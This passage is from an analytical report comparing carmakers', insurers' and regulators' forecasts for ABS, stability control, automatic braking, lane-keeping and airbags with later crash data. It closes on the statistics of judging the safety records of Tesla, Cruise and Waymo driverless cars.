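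Expert drivers carried out those tests, but ordinary drivers also did better with ABS. In *Comparison of the Braking Performance Achieved by Average Drivers* (Rompe, Schindler and Wallrich, 1987), they did better with ABS in all five manoeuvres tested. A 1986 German study, which Broughton and Baughan cite, used crashes of cars without ABS to estimate that fitting it to every car would reduce accidents involving injury or heavy damage by 10–15%.

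Carmakers' advertising was vaguer. The Los Angeles Times' *Anti-Lock Brakes Slammed by Insurance Study* reported that IIHS, the insurers' institute, accused them of running commercials that misleadingly implied ABS could prevent crashes through better stopping power. Ford's spokeswoman replied that ABS kept a car from spinning out under braking and was "a safety feature". Neither the implication nor the reply included a figure, so neither has a realisation ratio.

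The companies did invest in ABS. According to the Deseret News' *GM will install anti-lock brakes on most '92 cars*, General Motors made ABS standard on nearly two-thirds of its 1992 cars, two years before the first US crash studies of four-wheel ABS. Insurers and safety groups had also recommended it. The Roanoke Times' *New Brakes Not Fail-Safe, Study Finds* (1994) traces the enthusiasm of the companies, insurers and safety groups to the same test-track experiments.

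Companies' financial interests are easier to see in the debate over making ABS compulsory. In *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Antilock Brake Systems for Light Vehicles* (1996), NHTSA summarised more than 140 comments on a possible rule. The brake makers AlliedSignal and ITT Teves, which stood to sell more equipment, supported a requirement, as did Toyota. Ford, Chrysler, Honda, Volkswagen and several other carmakers wanted ABS to remain optional, while General Motors and BMW did not object to a rule but wanted more information first. Opponents argued, among other things, that the government should wait for conclusive evidence of fewer and less severe crashes, although Ford had already called ABS a safety feature without such evidence.

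### The crash record of anti-lock brakes

The first large American study of ABS appeared in January 1994. The Highway Loss Data Institute, a research group funded by insurers, examined about 95,000 claims and found little or no difference between 1991 cars without ABS and the 1992 versions of the same models, which had it. Claims data include many low-speed bumps that ABS could not prevent, so a modest benefit might not have shown up. A General Motors manager told the Roanoke Times, "There are a lot of benefits to ABS, and we know they're there."

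Later that year NHTSA published its own analysis of the early ABS cars, which found the 28% rise in fatal run-off-road crashes. Collisions with other vehicles on wet roads had fallen, but the two effects roughly cancelled, and NHTSA estimated that ABS had so far brought "little or no net accident reduction". According to NHTSA's press release, the agency's head said that ABS had done worse in some situations, "in contrast to expectations". The agency then indefinitely deferred any requirement for ABS in cars.

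Kahane and Dang re-examined the question using crash records from 1995 to 2007. They compared vehicles with four-wheel ABS to similar vehicles without it, and adjusted the fatal crash figures for airbags, which many models had gained at about the same time as ABS.

| Type of crash | Change with ABS, cars | Change with ABS, light trucks and vans |
|---|---|---|
| All fatal crashes | −1% | +1% |
| Fatal, vehicle ran off the road | +9% | +6% |
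| Fatal, vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or animal | −13% | −14% |
| All crashes, mostly non-fatal | −6% | −8% |

The 1% changes in all fatal crashes and the 6% increase for light trucks and vans could easily be due to chance. The other figures are statistically significant. The near-zero total for deaths combines a benefit and a harm. On wet, snowy or icy roads, where ABS is most likely to activate, fatal run-off-road crashes of cars rose by 34%. On the same roads, ABS reduced car drivers' at-fault collisions with other vehicles by 37%, counting crashes of every severity.

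The German forecast of 10–15% can be scored only roughly. Kahane and Dang found that non-fatal injury crashes fell by about as much as crashes in general, or 6% for cars. That would give a realisation ratio between 0.4 and 0.6, although the forecast was for a different country and also covered accidents with heavy damage but no injury. For deaths, the ratio would be close to zero. For accidents in general, the British survey's 3% would give a lower ratio than the American data, but its margin of error is too wide for a firm conclusion.

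General Motors was therefore partly right to insist in 1994 that ABS had benefits. Lau and Padmanaban of the consultancy Failure Analysis Associates were also partly right. Their 1996 study, which NHTSA discussed when it deferred the rule, reported fewer crashes overall with ABS and no measurable difference in fatal ones. NHTSA pointed out that their result was more favorable than other researchers' mainly because they compared different groups of vehicles. Thirteen years later, the agency's own study also found fewer crashes overall but no measurable difference in fatal ones.

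Brake suppliers have claimed more than this evidence supports. Bosch, the German company that introduced modern ABS for cars in 1978, wrote in a history of the product that its effect on road safety was so evident that carmakers committed themselves to fitting it on all cars built from mid-2004. *Effectiveness of ABS and Vehicle Stability Control Systems* (Burton, Delaney and colleagues, 2004) gives a narrower reason. It reports that European carmakers made the commitment in talks with the European Commission about protecting pedestrians, the group for which the evidence on deaths is most favorable.

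In the United States, General Motors considered making ABS optional again on some models to keep prices down. Some suppliers complained privately that the company was treating a life-saving device as a comfort feature, according to the trade publication WardsAuto. Neither position matched the crash data, which supported ABS as a way to prevent injuries and repair bills but not deaths.

### Explanations for the gap

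The carmakers' preferred explanation was driver ignorance. A General Motors vice president told WardsAuto that ABS "works exceedingly well" but that many drivers did not understand how to use it. There was good evidence that many drivers misunderstood ABS. Drivers had learned to pump the brakes in a skid, which can stop ABS from working, and some mistook the pedal's vibration for a fault. In a national telephone survey, NHTSA found that many drivers did not know what ABS did or even whether their car had it.

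From 1995 the regulator, carmakers, suppliers and insurers taught the public to press the brake pedal hard and keep it down. The increase in fatal run-off-road crashes shrank from 28% in the early data to 9% in the long-term study, as one would expect if inexperience had caused much of it. Kahane and Dang also cite research by Harless and Hoffer, which found that in 1993–1995 drivers who had been drinking had 64% more fatal crashes than expected in cars with ABS, while sober drivers had 11% fewer. The excess had disappeared by 1996–1998.

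Drivers' ignorance of ABS seems to be only part of the explanation, though. In the British survey, men aged up to 55 had 16% fewer accidents in cars with ABS, while older men had 10% more and women 18% more. Only the reduction among younger men was statistically significant. Drivers of ABS cars had fewer accidents the more they knew about the system, but even the best-informed older men reported more accidents than older men without ABS. Broughton and Baughan suggest that younger men may press the brake pedal harder or notice emergencies sooner.

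Some engineers suspected that panicking drivers were steering cars with ABS off the road. A car whose front wheels have locked slides straight ahead even if the driver turns the steering wheel, but ABS lets the driver keep steering while braking hard. NHTSA tested the engineers' theory in a driving simulator and on wet and dry test tracks. Drivers did sometimes steer too sharply, but few of them left the road as a result.

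Kahane and Dang offer a milder version of the idea. Hard braking on a wet road uses up most of the tyres' grip, so even moderate steering may start a slide that ABS cannot correct. This would fit their finding that fatal sideways impacts with trees, poles and other fixed objects rose by 30% in cars with ABS. They have no direct evidence for this explanation, and they admit they cannot convincingly explain the remaining increase.

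The increase is hard to explain by changes unrelated to ABS, such as carmakers giving the same models more powerful engines. Kahane and Dang divided the cars into four groups, one of which contained models that had dropped ABS as standard equipment. In that group the cars with ABS were generally older, so a trend towards sportier cars should have made run-off-road crashes more common in the cars without ABS. On slippery roads, these crashes were still more common with ABS in all four groups.

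### Behavioural adaptation

Another possibility is behavioural adaptation: drivers who trust their brakes may go faster or follow more closely. Evans thought this happened to some degree. When he asked audiences and acquaintances, many said they sometimes drove faster because their car had ABS, and none was confident of ever having driven slower because of it. He admitted to driving faster himself, for instance on slush. The people he asked were not a random sample, and he did not treat them as one.

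Evans also found that, in Oregon, owners of the General Motors models with ABS had 18% more speeding convictions, relative to other offences, than owners of the previous year's models. The age of the cars could explain the difference, and some drivers may have been in a different vehicle when the police stopped them. A Norwegian study of 213 taxis found that drivers with ABS followed other vehicles more closely.

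The Munich taxi trial is the best-known experiment on the subject. It was better designed than most because drivers received taxis with or without ABS at random, so cautious drivers could not choose the safer car. The two groups had different kinds of crashes but the same overall crash rate. Evans thought the crashes that ABS seemed to cause were less severe than those it prevented, so ABS probably still reduced harm. Behavioural adaptation could explain the result, but so could ABS simply replacing one type of crash with another.

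NHTSA studied whether drivers on real roads adapt to ABS by driving faster. In *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.1*, Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues (2001) measured the speeds of passing cars in Ohio with a laser gun, filmed their number plates and used registration records to identify which cars had ABS. They found no significant difference in speed on wet or dry roads, although the average was slightly higher for cars with ABS at every site.

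The agency's next experiment controlled for differences between drivers. Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues (2002), in *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.2*, lent each driver an instrumented car for two months, with ABS working for one month and not for the other. ABS made no significant difference to speed, acceleration, following distance, lane changes or overtaking. The instruments did detect the expected differences between younger and older drivers, so they could have detected changes in behaviour of that size.

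In an earlier test-track study, people drove faster and braked later with ABS. But those drivers had been told about its benefits and had practised with it, while the comparison group had received no explanation. The experiment may therefore have measured the effect of hearing about the benefits as well as the effect of the brakes.

Neither road study can rule out a small change. Evans had argued that a speed increase of about 1% could matter for rollovers and would be extremely difficult to observe in traffic, and the consistent but statistically insignificant differences in Ohio are compatible with such an increase. However, the timing is evidence against adaptation as the main explanation. If drivers had gradually learned to rely on ABS, they should have taken more risks over the years, but the excess of run-off-road crashes fell by two-thirds.

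### Stability control

Stability control uses much of the same hardware as ABS but depends less on the driver. ABS can act only after the driver presses the brake pedal. Stability control compares the driver's steering with the car's actual movement, and it can brake a single wheel or cut engine power before the driver notices a problem. Mercedes-Benz first offered it in 1997.

Early claims were large. In a review for an Australian motoring club, Burton and colleagues found published claims of an overall improvement of about 20%, with some reductions in crashes and injuries of up to 35%. They called the evidence promising but inconclusive. In 2005 General Motors announced that stability control, which it described as "proven life-saving" technology, would become standard on its cars and trucks for retail customers (Automotive Fleet, 2005).

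NHTSA's 2007 evaluation, which Kahane and Dang summarise, compared vehicles that had both stability control and ABS with the same models when they had only ABS.

| Type of crash | Reduction, cars | Reduction, light trucks and vans |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal, vehicle ran off the road | 36% | 70% |
| All fatal crashes | 14% | 28% |
| All crashes, mostly non-fatal | 8% | 10% |

In cars, stability control reduced fatal run-off-road crashes by as much as the highest early claim, and in light trucks and vans by twice as much. These are the crashes in which a driver is most likely to have lost control. The 20% "overall" figure is about right if it refers to fatal crashes, since it lies between the results for the two vehicle groups, but it is at least twice the reduction in all crashes.

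The benefit of stability control was large enough to outweigh the harm that ABS seemed to do. If ABS raises fatal run-off-road crashes of cars by 9% and stability control then removes 36% of them, a car with both systems has about 30% fewer such crashes than a car with neither (1.09 × 0.64 ≈ 0.70). Kahane and Dang caution that the figures for stability control were early, based on crashes up to 2004 and on the models that had it by then.

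General Motors had better grounds for confidence in stability control than in ABS. It made ABS standard on the basis of test-track results, but before its announcement on stability control, NHTSA had already published preliminary crash data showing large reductions in fatal single-vehicle crashes. The early claims that Burton and colleagues collected were also based on comparing vehicles with and without the system, rather than extrapolating from brake tests. Regulation followed quickly. Congress asked for a rule in 2005, NHTSA issued one in 2007, and all new cars and light trucks had to comply by September 2011.

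### Automatic emergency braking

In 2016, 20 carmakers pledged to make automatic emergency braking standard on nearly all new cars in the United States by September 2022. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurers' organization, forecast that the pledge would prevent 28,000 crashes, and later raised the figure to 42,000. The forecast helped the carmakers present their voluntary pledge as a good substitute for regulation.

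These figures may seem low for a device that almost every new car would have, because they count only the crashes prevented by getting the brakes into cars earlier than a regulation would have. IIHS assumed that the pledge would save three years. Checking the forecast therefore requires knowing when a regulation would have taken effect without the pledge. NHTSA issued a rule in 2024 with a 2029 deadline, and carmakers have challenged the rule in court. But it requires much more of the brakes than the pledge did, so its date isn't a fair substitute. National totals don't help either, because US police record more than a million rear-end crashes a year, and a reduction of 42,000 over several years would be too small to distinguish from normal variation.

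How well the brakes work is much easier to check. The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS) is a joint project of NHTSA and carmakers, which share data on individual vehicles' equipment. Its 2025 report, *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance*, covers 98 million vehicles from nine manufacturers. Analysts matched the vehicles to police reports from 16 states and found 7.7 million that had crashed, including 2.1 million in crashes relevant to the systems studied.

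Cars with automatic braking ran into the back of another vehicle 49% less often than cars without it. The reduction grew from 46% for model years 2015–2017 to 52% for 2021–2023, so the systems have improved. They work less well in heavy vehicles. Rear-end crashes were about 4% less frequent for every 1,000 pounds less weight. If Americans keep buying heavier cars, they will lose some of the gain from better sensors and software.

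The carmakers had an obvious interest in the result. A Honda executive co-chaired the governing board with a NHTSA official, and the non-profit MITRE Corporation did the analysis at the partners' direction. However, the crash reports came from the police, and IIHS had already found in its own research that automatic braking with a collision warning cut rear-end crashes by about half. The insurers' result was unusually close to that of the carmakers and the regulator.

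The 49% figure may understate the benefit. PARTS recorded whether a car was built with the system, but not whether the driver had turned it off. It also counted only prevented crashes as a benefit, so a car that hit the one in front at 10 miles an hour instead of 40 still counted as a failure.

Braking systems designed to detect people reduced frontal crashes with pedestrians and other non-motorists by 9%, less than a fifth of the 49% reduction in rear-end crashes. It was the first statistically significant reduction PARTS had found in such crashes. Rear-end crashes are common but seldom fatal, while crashes with pedestrians often are. A forecast that applied the 49% to road deaths would therefore greatly exaggerate the number of lives saved.

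### Lane-keeping systems

Lane-keeping systems are meant to prevent a deadlier kind of crash, in which a vehicle drifts off the road and may hit a tree or roll over. PARTS studied lane departure warnings, lane-keeping assistance (which steers the car back when it drifts) and lane centering (which steers continuously). Combinations that included active steering reduced single-vehicle road-departure crashes, but PARTS describes the reductions as low, and they varied with the speed limit.

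Part of the reason may be that so many drivers turn these systems off. PARTS counted their cars as equipped, so its results cannot show whether the shortfall came from the systems' design or from annoyed owners switching them off.

Lane-keeping is also harder than automatic braking. The system has to find the edge of the lane, which may be worn away or under snow, and a gentle correction won't help a driver who has entered a bend much too fast. Stability control can act in that situation, and most recent cars already have it. Lane-keeping may therefore have fewer crashes left to prevent than a count of all road departures suggests.

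### Volvo's goal for 2020

Volvo's stated vision, the most ambitious of any carmaker, was that by 2020 nobody should be killed or seriously injured in a new Volvo. People died in Volvos after that date, and the company later said that the goal had never been a target. The word "should" partly supports Volvo, but the vision also specified a date and zero deaths or serious injuries, and many car buyers must have taken it as a statement about how safe the cars would be.

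Swedish researchers reviewed 62 fatal crashes and concluded that the safety equipment available in 2019 could have prevented almost half of the deaths. This estimate depends on the reviewers' judgement of how each crash would have gone with the equipment. The benefit is large for equipment that carmakers could already supply, but even if every car had carried it, deaths would have been far from zero just before Volvo's deadline for eliminating them.

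## Estimates from carmakers that opposed a safety rule

Most of the high forecasts described so far came from businesses that stood to gain if people believed them. If the forecasters were simply enthusiastic about technology, they should have been just as hopeful about devices they did not want to fit. If they were influenced by financial interest, they should have predicted small benefits and high costs for compulsory devices their companies expected to pay for. Airbags provide the best test, because US carmakers resisted an airbag requirement for about twenty years and then put airbags in almost every car.

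### Airbag forecasts of the 1970s and 1980s

An airbag is a passive restraint, meaning it protects people without any action on their part. This mattered in the late 1970s, when only 10–15% of American drivers wore a seat belt. The US government first proposed requiring airbags in 1969, with a start date of January 1972. After two decades of delays and lawsuits, Congress passed a law in 1991 that made them effectively compulsory.

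*Passive Restraint Systems; The Bag and the Belt*, a chapter of a 1982 review by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, sets out the rival estimates. General Motors concluded in 1976 that airbags reduced injuries by 6–20%. NHTSA identified two possible sources of serious bias in the study and argued that the data supported a figure of 30–60%. General Motors stood by its method. In 1977 NHTSA estimated that airbags alone would prevent 40% of deaths, and airbags with lap belts 66%.

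The highest estimate came from research published in 1976 by IIHS, the insurers' institute. Its researchers calculated that, of every 1,000 people in severe frontal crashes, 19.4 would die without any restraint and 4.0 with an airbag, a reduction of 79%. They inferred the deaths from injury scores rather than counting them. Only about 10,000 cars on American roads had airbags, nearly all of them large General Motors models, so there were few deaths to count.

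William Coleman, President Ford's transportation secretary, estimated that airbags in every car would probably save more than 12,000 lives a year. That was more than two in five of the roughly 27,000 people then dying each year in the front seats of cars. By 1982, estimates for passive restraints of all kinds, including belts that fasten themselves, had fallen to between 6,000 and 9,000 lives a year.

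Outside economists disagreed about whether airbags were worth their price. Another chapter of the 1982 review, *Cost-Benefit Analyses of Passive Restraints*, compares their work. Arnould and Grabowski estimated that airbags would produce anything from an annual net loss of $4.9 billion to a net gain of $6.6 billion, and thought a loss quite likely. In a study sponsored by five large car insurers, Nordhaus found a total net gain of $47 billion if every car had airbags. Graham, Henrion and Morgan calculated that a law requiring people to wear seat belts would give the best return for its cost, but that adding airbags would save the most lives. General Motors had also recommended a belt law to the government in 1981, arguing that it would work better and sooner than passive restraints at a fraction of the cost.

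### The lives airbags saved

NHTSA estimates that frontal airbags saved about 50,000 lives in the United States from 1987 to 2017, including about 2,800 in 2017, when most cars on the road had them. The 2017 figure gives Coleman's forecast a realisation ratio of only 0.23.

| Source of estimate | Predicted effect of airbags |
|---|---|
| General Motors, 1976 | 6–20% fewer injuries |
| NHTSA, reviewing the General Motors study | 30–60% fewer injuries |
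| IIHS, 1976 | 79% fewer deaths in severe frontal crashes |
| NHTSA, 1977 | 40% fewer deaths with the airbag alone |
| NHTSA, after decades of use | 14% fewer deaths among unbelted people, 11% among belted people |

General Motors came closest, with a range that included the effect NHTSA later found. The agency's own 1977 estimate for airbags alone was nearly three times too high. But the company may have been partly lucky, because it had estimated injuries rather than deaths. Airbags rarely inflate in minor crashes, so they should prevent a smaller share of injuries than of deaths. NHTSA may also have been right about the flaws in the company's study, even though its own estimate was less accurate.

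Thompson, Segui-Gomez and Graham (2002), in *Validating Benefit and Cost Estimates*, examined the forecast behind the government's 1984 rule on passive restraints. When they put figures for 1997 into the original model, it no longer gave valid results. They therefore ran the 1984 figures through a model published in 1997, which was based on real crashes and the cost of parts in dismantled airbags. Airbags looked more cost-effective with the old figures than with the new ones.

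The most important errors in the 1984 figures were overestimating how well airbags work, overestimating how many people would be killed or injured without them, and underestimating how many would wear seat belts. All three made airbags look more valuable than they turned out to be, though Thompson and colleagues still judged airbags a reasonable investment in safety.

Belt use matters because an airbag can't save someone whom a belt has already saved. *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (Kahane, 2015) reports that 86% of people on the road wore belts in 2012. If belts halve the risk of death, and belted and unbelted people crash equally often, raising belt use from 12% to 86% would cut deaths by about 40% even without airbags. By this rough calculation, airbags would have saved about 4,600 lives in 2017 if belt use had stayed at 12%. Coleman could hardly have foreseen the change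 in belt use, but it explains less than half of the shortfall.

*Validating Regulatory Analysis* (2005), a review by the White House Office of Management and Budget, later assessed the same forecast. It found that the government had overestimated the benefit of a driver's airbag by a factor of 2.5 and the extra benefit of a passenger's airbag by a factor of 4.1, which give realisation ratios of 0.40 and 0.24. These figures come from the study by Thompson and colleagues, so they do not independently confirm it. John Graham, one of that study's authors, headed the part of the budget office that compiled the review.

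The 1982 review was also optimistic about side effects. It considered fears that airbags might injure children who were not properly restrained, but concluded from the record of those roughly 10,000 cars that the danger was not significant. In the 1990s airbags killed children who were sitting too close to them, and carmakers redesigned the bags from 1998. The early fleet was too small, and carried too few children in the front, to reveal such a rare danger.

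### Airbag costs and carmakers' promises

General Motors was much less accurate at forecasting how many of its cars would have airbags. In 1970 it told the government that it would provide them on all its cars by 1975. In 1973 it cut its production plan for the 1974 and 1975 models from 1 million cars with airbags to 150,000. It built about 10,000 such cars over three model years and then stopped, citing a lack of demand. Company officials later acknowledged that General Motors had done too little to promote airbags. The realisation ratio is about 0.01 against the original plan for 1 million cars.

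A production plan isn't quite a forecast, and the company also blamed tooling problems and the government's changing standards. But the timing suggests that avoiding a requirement was a motive. According to *Passive Restraint Systems; The Bag and the Belt*, every carmaker proposal to introduce passive restraints voluntarily came in response to a proposed rule, and the companies scaled back their plans when the government delayed or weakened the rule. A company that wants to avoid a requirement has reason to play down what the device can do and to exaggerate how many it will install voluntarily.

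Carmakers also tended to overestimate the cost of airbags. Abeles, Burke and colleagues (2004), in *Analysis of Auto Industry and Consumer Response to Regulations and Technological Change*, concluded that the industry sometimes did this intentionally, for example by assuming that it would make only small numbers. Costs fell dramatically once mass production began, and the requirement had little effect on car sales. Abeles and colleagues wrote their history for California's air regulator, which was preparing rules that carmakers might also resist, but they found that government agencies and safety campaigners had often underestimated the cost.

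### The European carmakers' study

European carmakers faced a similar dispute in 2017, when the European Commission was deciding which safety features to require in new vehicles. Their trade association, ACEA, commissioned TRL, the British consultancy that had also studied driverless cars, to research eight of the proposals. These included speed assistance, which helps drivers keep to the limit, and systems that detect people behind a reversing vehicle. In *Estimating the casualty benefits associated with proposed amendments*, Barrow, Cuerden and colleagues (2018) first used British accident records to count the casualties that each measure might affect. These counts, called target populations, were not forecasts of lives saved.

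TRL also produced the Commission's forecast. *Cost-effectiveness analysis of Policy Options* (Seidl, Khatry and colleagues, 2018) estimated how many deaths three increasingly demanding packages of features would prevent in the European Union from 2021 to 2037, compared with leaving carmakers to add them voluntarily.

| Package | Deaths prevented, all vehicles | Initial cost per car | Benefits divided by costs, cars |
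|---|---|---|---|
| Widely available features | 14,639 | €201 | 2.95 |
| Added protection for pedestrians and cyclists, and driver-attention systems | 22,951 | €360 | 2.14 |
| Further features that few vehicles had | 24,974 | €516 | 1.39 |

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, lists TRL's model among those used in the official impact assessment. According to Hynd's *General Safety Regulation* (2025), TRL had been advising the Commission on these rules since 2014. Hynd, now TRL's chief scientist, was an author of both the ACEA study and the Commission's forecast, so any agreement between the two is weak evidence that either is right.

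ACEA had good reason to want lower estimates. If the estimated benefits of the most demanding package for cars were 40% too high, the package's costs would slightly exceed its benefits. Yet ACEA's data mostly raised the Commission's figures. TRL had started with British casualty figures and used ACEA's accident analyses to adjust them towards an average that included Germany and, for some measures, France. Of the twelve adjustments, which covered deaths, serious injuries and slight injuries, nine raised the target population, two lowered it and one left it unchanged.

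For speed assistance in lorries and buses, ACEA's data raised the count of relevant deaths by 64% and multiplied the count of serious injuries by five and a half. The main reduction was a 20% drop in the count of relevant deaths for measures to help lorry and bus drivers see pedestrians and cyclists. TRL also relied partly on its work for ACEA when it estimated that speed assistance would prevent 19% of the relevant deaths involving cars. ACEA would probably not have supplied such numbers if it had been determined to make the rules look useless, though it may have had little choice about what the accident records contained.

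The baseline, which the Commission supplied, is a more obvious way the estimate could exaggerate the benefits. In the main estimate, TRL subtracts the effects of safety equipment from a baseline that stays at 25,619 road deaths a year until 2037. Deaths had fallen from 30,685 in 2011 to that level in 2016. An alternative baseline falls only to 22,105 by 2037. If roads become safer for other reasons, the new equipment will have fewer deaths to prevent, as happened with airbags.

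### The US dispute over automatic braking

NHTSA's 2024 rule would require automatic emergency braking in nearly all new cars and light trucks in the United States from September 2029. Carmakers are fighting the rule, and their main trade body, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, went to court over it in January 2025. Its *Automakers Seek Repeal of Biden Department of Transportation’s Flawed Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025) nonetheless called the technology "game-changing". Existing systems have roughly halved rear-end crashes, so the dispute is over how much better they must become.

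The rule requires a car to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds of up to 62 miles an hour. The Alliance called this "practically impossible with available technology", according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Administration Reviewing US Automatic Emergency Braking Rule* (2025). Toyota, Volkswagen and the Alliance had already petitioned NHTSA to reconsider, but the agency kept the 2029 deadline in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024).

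The new administration was more receptive and told the court in March 2026 that it was preparing to amend the rule, according to the law firm Nelson Mullins' *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. The case remained on hold. On 24 November, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline to September 2031. In the agency's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, its administrator said the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". Preliminary tests of 2025 models had shown that the brakes could not consistently avoid collisions at high speed or in poor light.

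NHTSA has only proposed the delay, and the 2029 deadline still applies until the agency makes the change final. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) called the delay unnecessary, since 90% of new cars already have some form of automatic braking. This alliance of safety groups also includes insurers, so it too has members who would benefit from the rule.

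A car can have automatic braking and still fail the new tests, so the 90% figure does not refute the carmakers' objection. The test results support the Alliance's claim about the technology available in 2025, but are weaker evidence about what carmakers could build by 2029. Airbags became far cheaper once companies had to make them in large numbers, and a firm deadline might similarly make sensors cheaper. A later deadline also makes the carmakers' prediction harder to check, since they will have less reason to meet the standard by the original date.

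### How often official forecasts are too high

NHTSA's airbag forecast erred in the direction typical of official estimates. The Office of Management and Budget compared forecasts for 47 US regulations with later evidence, counting an estimate as accurate if the outcome was within 25% of it. It had evidence on benefits for 39 of them. Resources for the Future, a research group, has made similar comparisons, mainly for environmental rules. The Cato Institute, a think tank critical of regulation, reports its results.

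| Set of benefit estimates | Too high | About right | Too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget office, all 39 | 19 | 18 | 2 |
| Budget office, without 13 pesticide rules | 18 | 6 | 2 |
| Resources for the Future, 22 | 10 | 6 | 6 |

The row without pesticide rules is probably the better guide to estimates for safety equipment. The budget office measured the benefit of banning a pesticide as the amount no longer used, so the estimate for any ban that stayed in force was accurate by definition. Without these rules, 69% of the estimates were too high. Resources for the Future found a lower share, 45%, and a more even spread of errors. Neither group chose its rules at random, so the true share of overestimates could be quite different.

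NHTSA had the best record of any agency, according to the budget office, although it overestimated the benefits of five of the eight rules examined. For example, it overestimated the benefit of the high-mounted rear brake light by a factor of eight. It also underestimated two benefits by a factor of two or more: those of side-impact protection in light trucks and reflective tape on heavy trucks.

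Some of the worst errors came from the US workplace-safety regulator. It predicted that a rule on electrical work would prevent 97 of 235 deaths a year, but researchers who later tried to reconstruct the baseline could find only 135 deaths a year. The regulator often doubled official counts to allow for unreported deaths. It also predicted that a scaffolding rule would reduce deaths by about 42, but scaffolding deaths fell by only four between 1996 and 2002.

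These official forecasts are an imperfect benchmark for honest error, because an agency that proposes a rule wants it to look worthwhile. The budget office suggested this explanation, but it has an interest too, since part of its job is to restrain agencies. Still, the figures show that a carmaker's forecast can be much too high without being any worse than a regulator's. Official cost estimates were less skewed. In the budget office's review, 16 were too high, 12 too low and 12 accurate.

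The airbag dispute suggests that carmakers' estimates reflect their interests rather than a general optimism about technology. General Motors predicted small benefits from airbags, which it did not want to fit, while British carmakers seeking support for driverless cars published estimates of large benefits. However, the evidence for deliberately low estimates comes mainly from airbags, and ACEA's data is a counterexample.

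General Motors' relative accuracy about airbags is not good evidence that it was more candid than the regulator. When most forecasts of a benefit are too high, a company with a motive to give a low estimate will often be closer to the truth. The same motive made the industry's cost estimates less accurate.

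## Tesla, Cruise and Waymo safety figures under outside examination

It took decades to check the airbag forecasts. Outsiders could check a company's claim that its cars currently crash less than other cars within months if they had the number of crashes and the miles driven. The company always has the mileage data and often has the best crash records. Tesla, Cruise and Waymo have all published such claims, with very different results once outsiders obtained the data.

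### Conditions for a fair comparison

Operators of driverless cars have a stricter duty to report crashes than human drivers do, which can reverse the result of a comparison between them. NHTSA relaxed that duty in 2025. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 reportable crashes on public roads over about 50 million miles to the end of 2024, or 7.4 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, which makes Waymo look 83% worse. For *Rise of the machines*, a study funded by IIHS, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the description of each Waymo crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for only 64, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% below the human rate.

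A tow can indicate less damage for an automated car than for a human-driven one, because fleet operators send a tow truck whenever a car can't resume driving itself, however light the damage. In the federal reports that *Where ADS Crashes Differ* analysed, only the automated car needed a tow in 791 crashes and only the other party's vehicle in 159, although the automated car was usually stationary when it was hit.

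The human and driverless figures also need to cover similar roads. Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways in those years, so Teoh and colleagues removed freeway crashes and freeway miles from the human figures, but they could not match streets within a city. Nearly half of Waymo's 64 crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes. Time of day is another gap, because human crash rates rise late at night but the official mileage figures are annual averages.

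Vehicles and drivers are harder to match, and the right comparison depends on the question. Fleet cars are new, and many new cars have automatic braking, which halves rear-end crashes. The human average also includes people who are drunk, asleep or on the phone. Comparing a robotaxi with that average shows what happens if it replaces typical driving, but not whether it drives as well as a careful person in a new car.

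### How many miles without a death

Deaths are so rare that a fleet can go a long way without one by luck. Suppose fatal crashes occur independently at a constant rate of p per mile. The chance of driving N miles without one is then e^(−pN). To rule out the human rate with 95% confidence, a fleet needs enough miles to bring that chance down to 5%:

N = −ln(0.05) ÷ p ≈ 3 ÷ p

*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) gives the general formula for how many test miles are needed to show that automated vehicles are at least as safe as human drivers. RAND, a US research organisation, had applied the same reasoning in 2016. Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles in 2013 and 32,719 people died, about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing three by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance automated vehicles would have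 to drive without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher.

Each fatal crash increases the number of miles needed. The table also gives the miles needed against a more relevant benchmark, the rate for human drivers off the freeway in the urban areas that Teoh and colleagues studied. Those drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. This rate is higher than the other benchmark partly because it counts crashed vehicles rather than deaths.

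| Fatal crashes so far | Miles needed, US deaths per mile | Miles needed, urban streets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | 136 million |
| 1 | 435 million | 215 million |
| 2 | 578 million | 286 million |
| 3 | 711 million | 352 million |

Passing the test would show only that the fleet's rate is below the human one. A small improvement takes far longer to show. A fleet that was 20% safer than human drivers would need to drive about 5 billion miles to prove that it was safer at all, and about 43 people would die over that distance.

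Some statisticians try to reduce the miles of driving needed to assess safety by counting other evidence, such as simulation and engineering analysis. Under the prior beliefs assumed in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), 69 million miles without a death would be enough, instead of 275 million. This reduction depends on those beliefs being justified. If the fleet had 43 deaths, however, the same method would require 10 to 20 times as many miles as other Bayesian methods.

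### The 40% claim for Tesla's Autosteer

In May 2016 a Tesla Model S using Autopilot, the company's driver assistance system, drove under a lorry trailer in Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. NHTSA opened an investigation and closed it in January 2017 without finding a defect. The agency also reported that crashes severe enough to set off an airbag had fallen by almost 40% after Tesla installed Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers. It calculated this figure from Tesla's data but did not publish the crash counts or the mileage.

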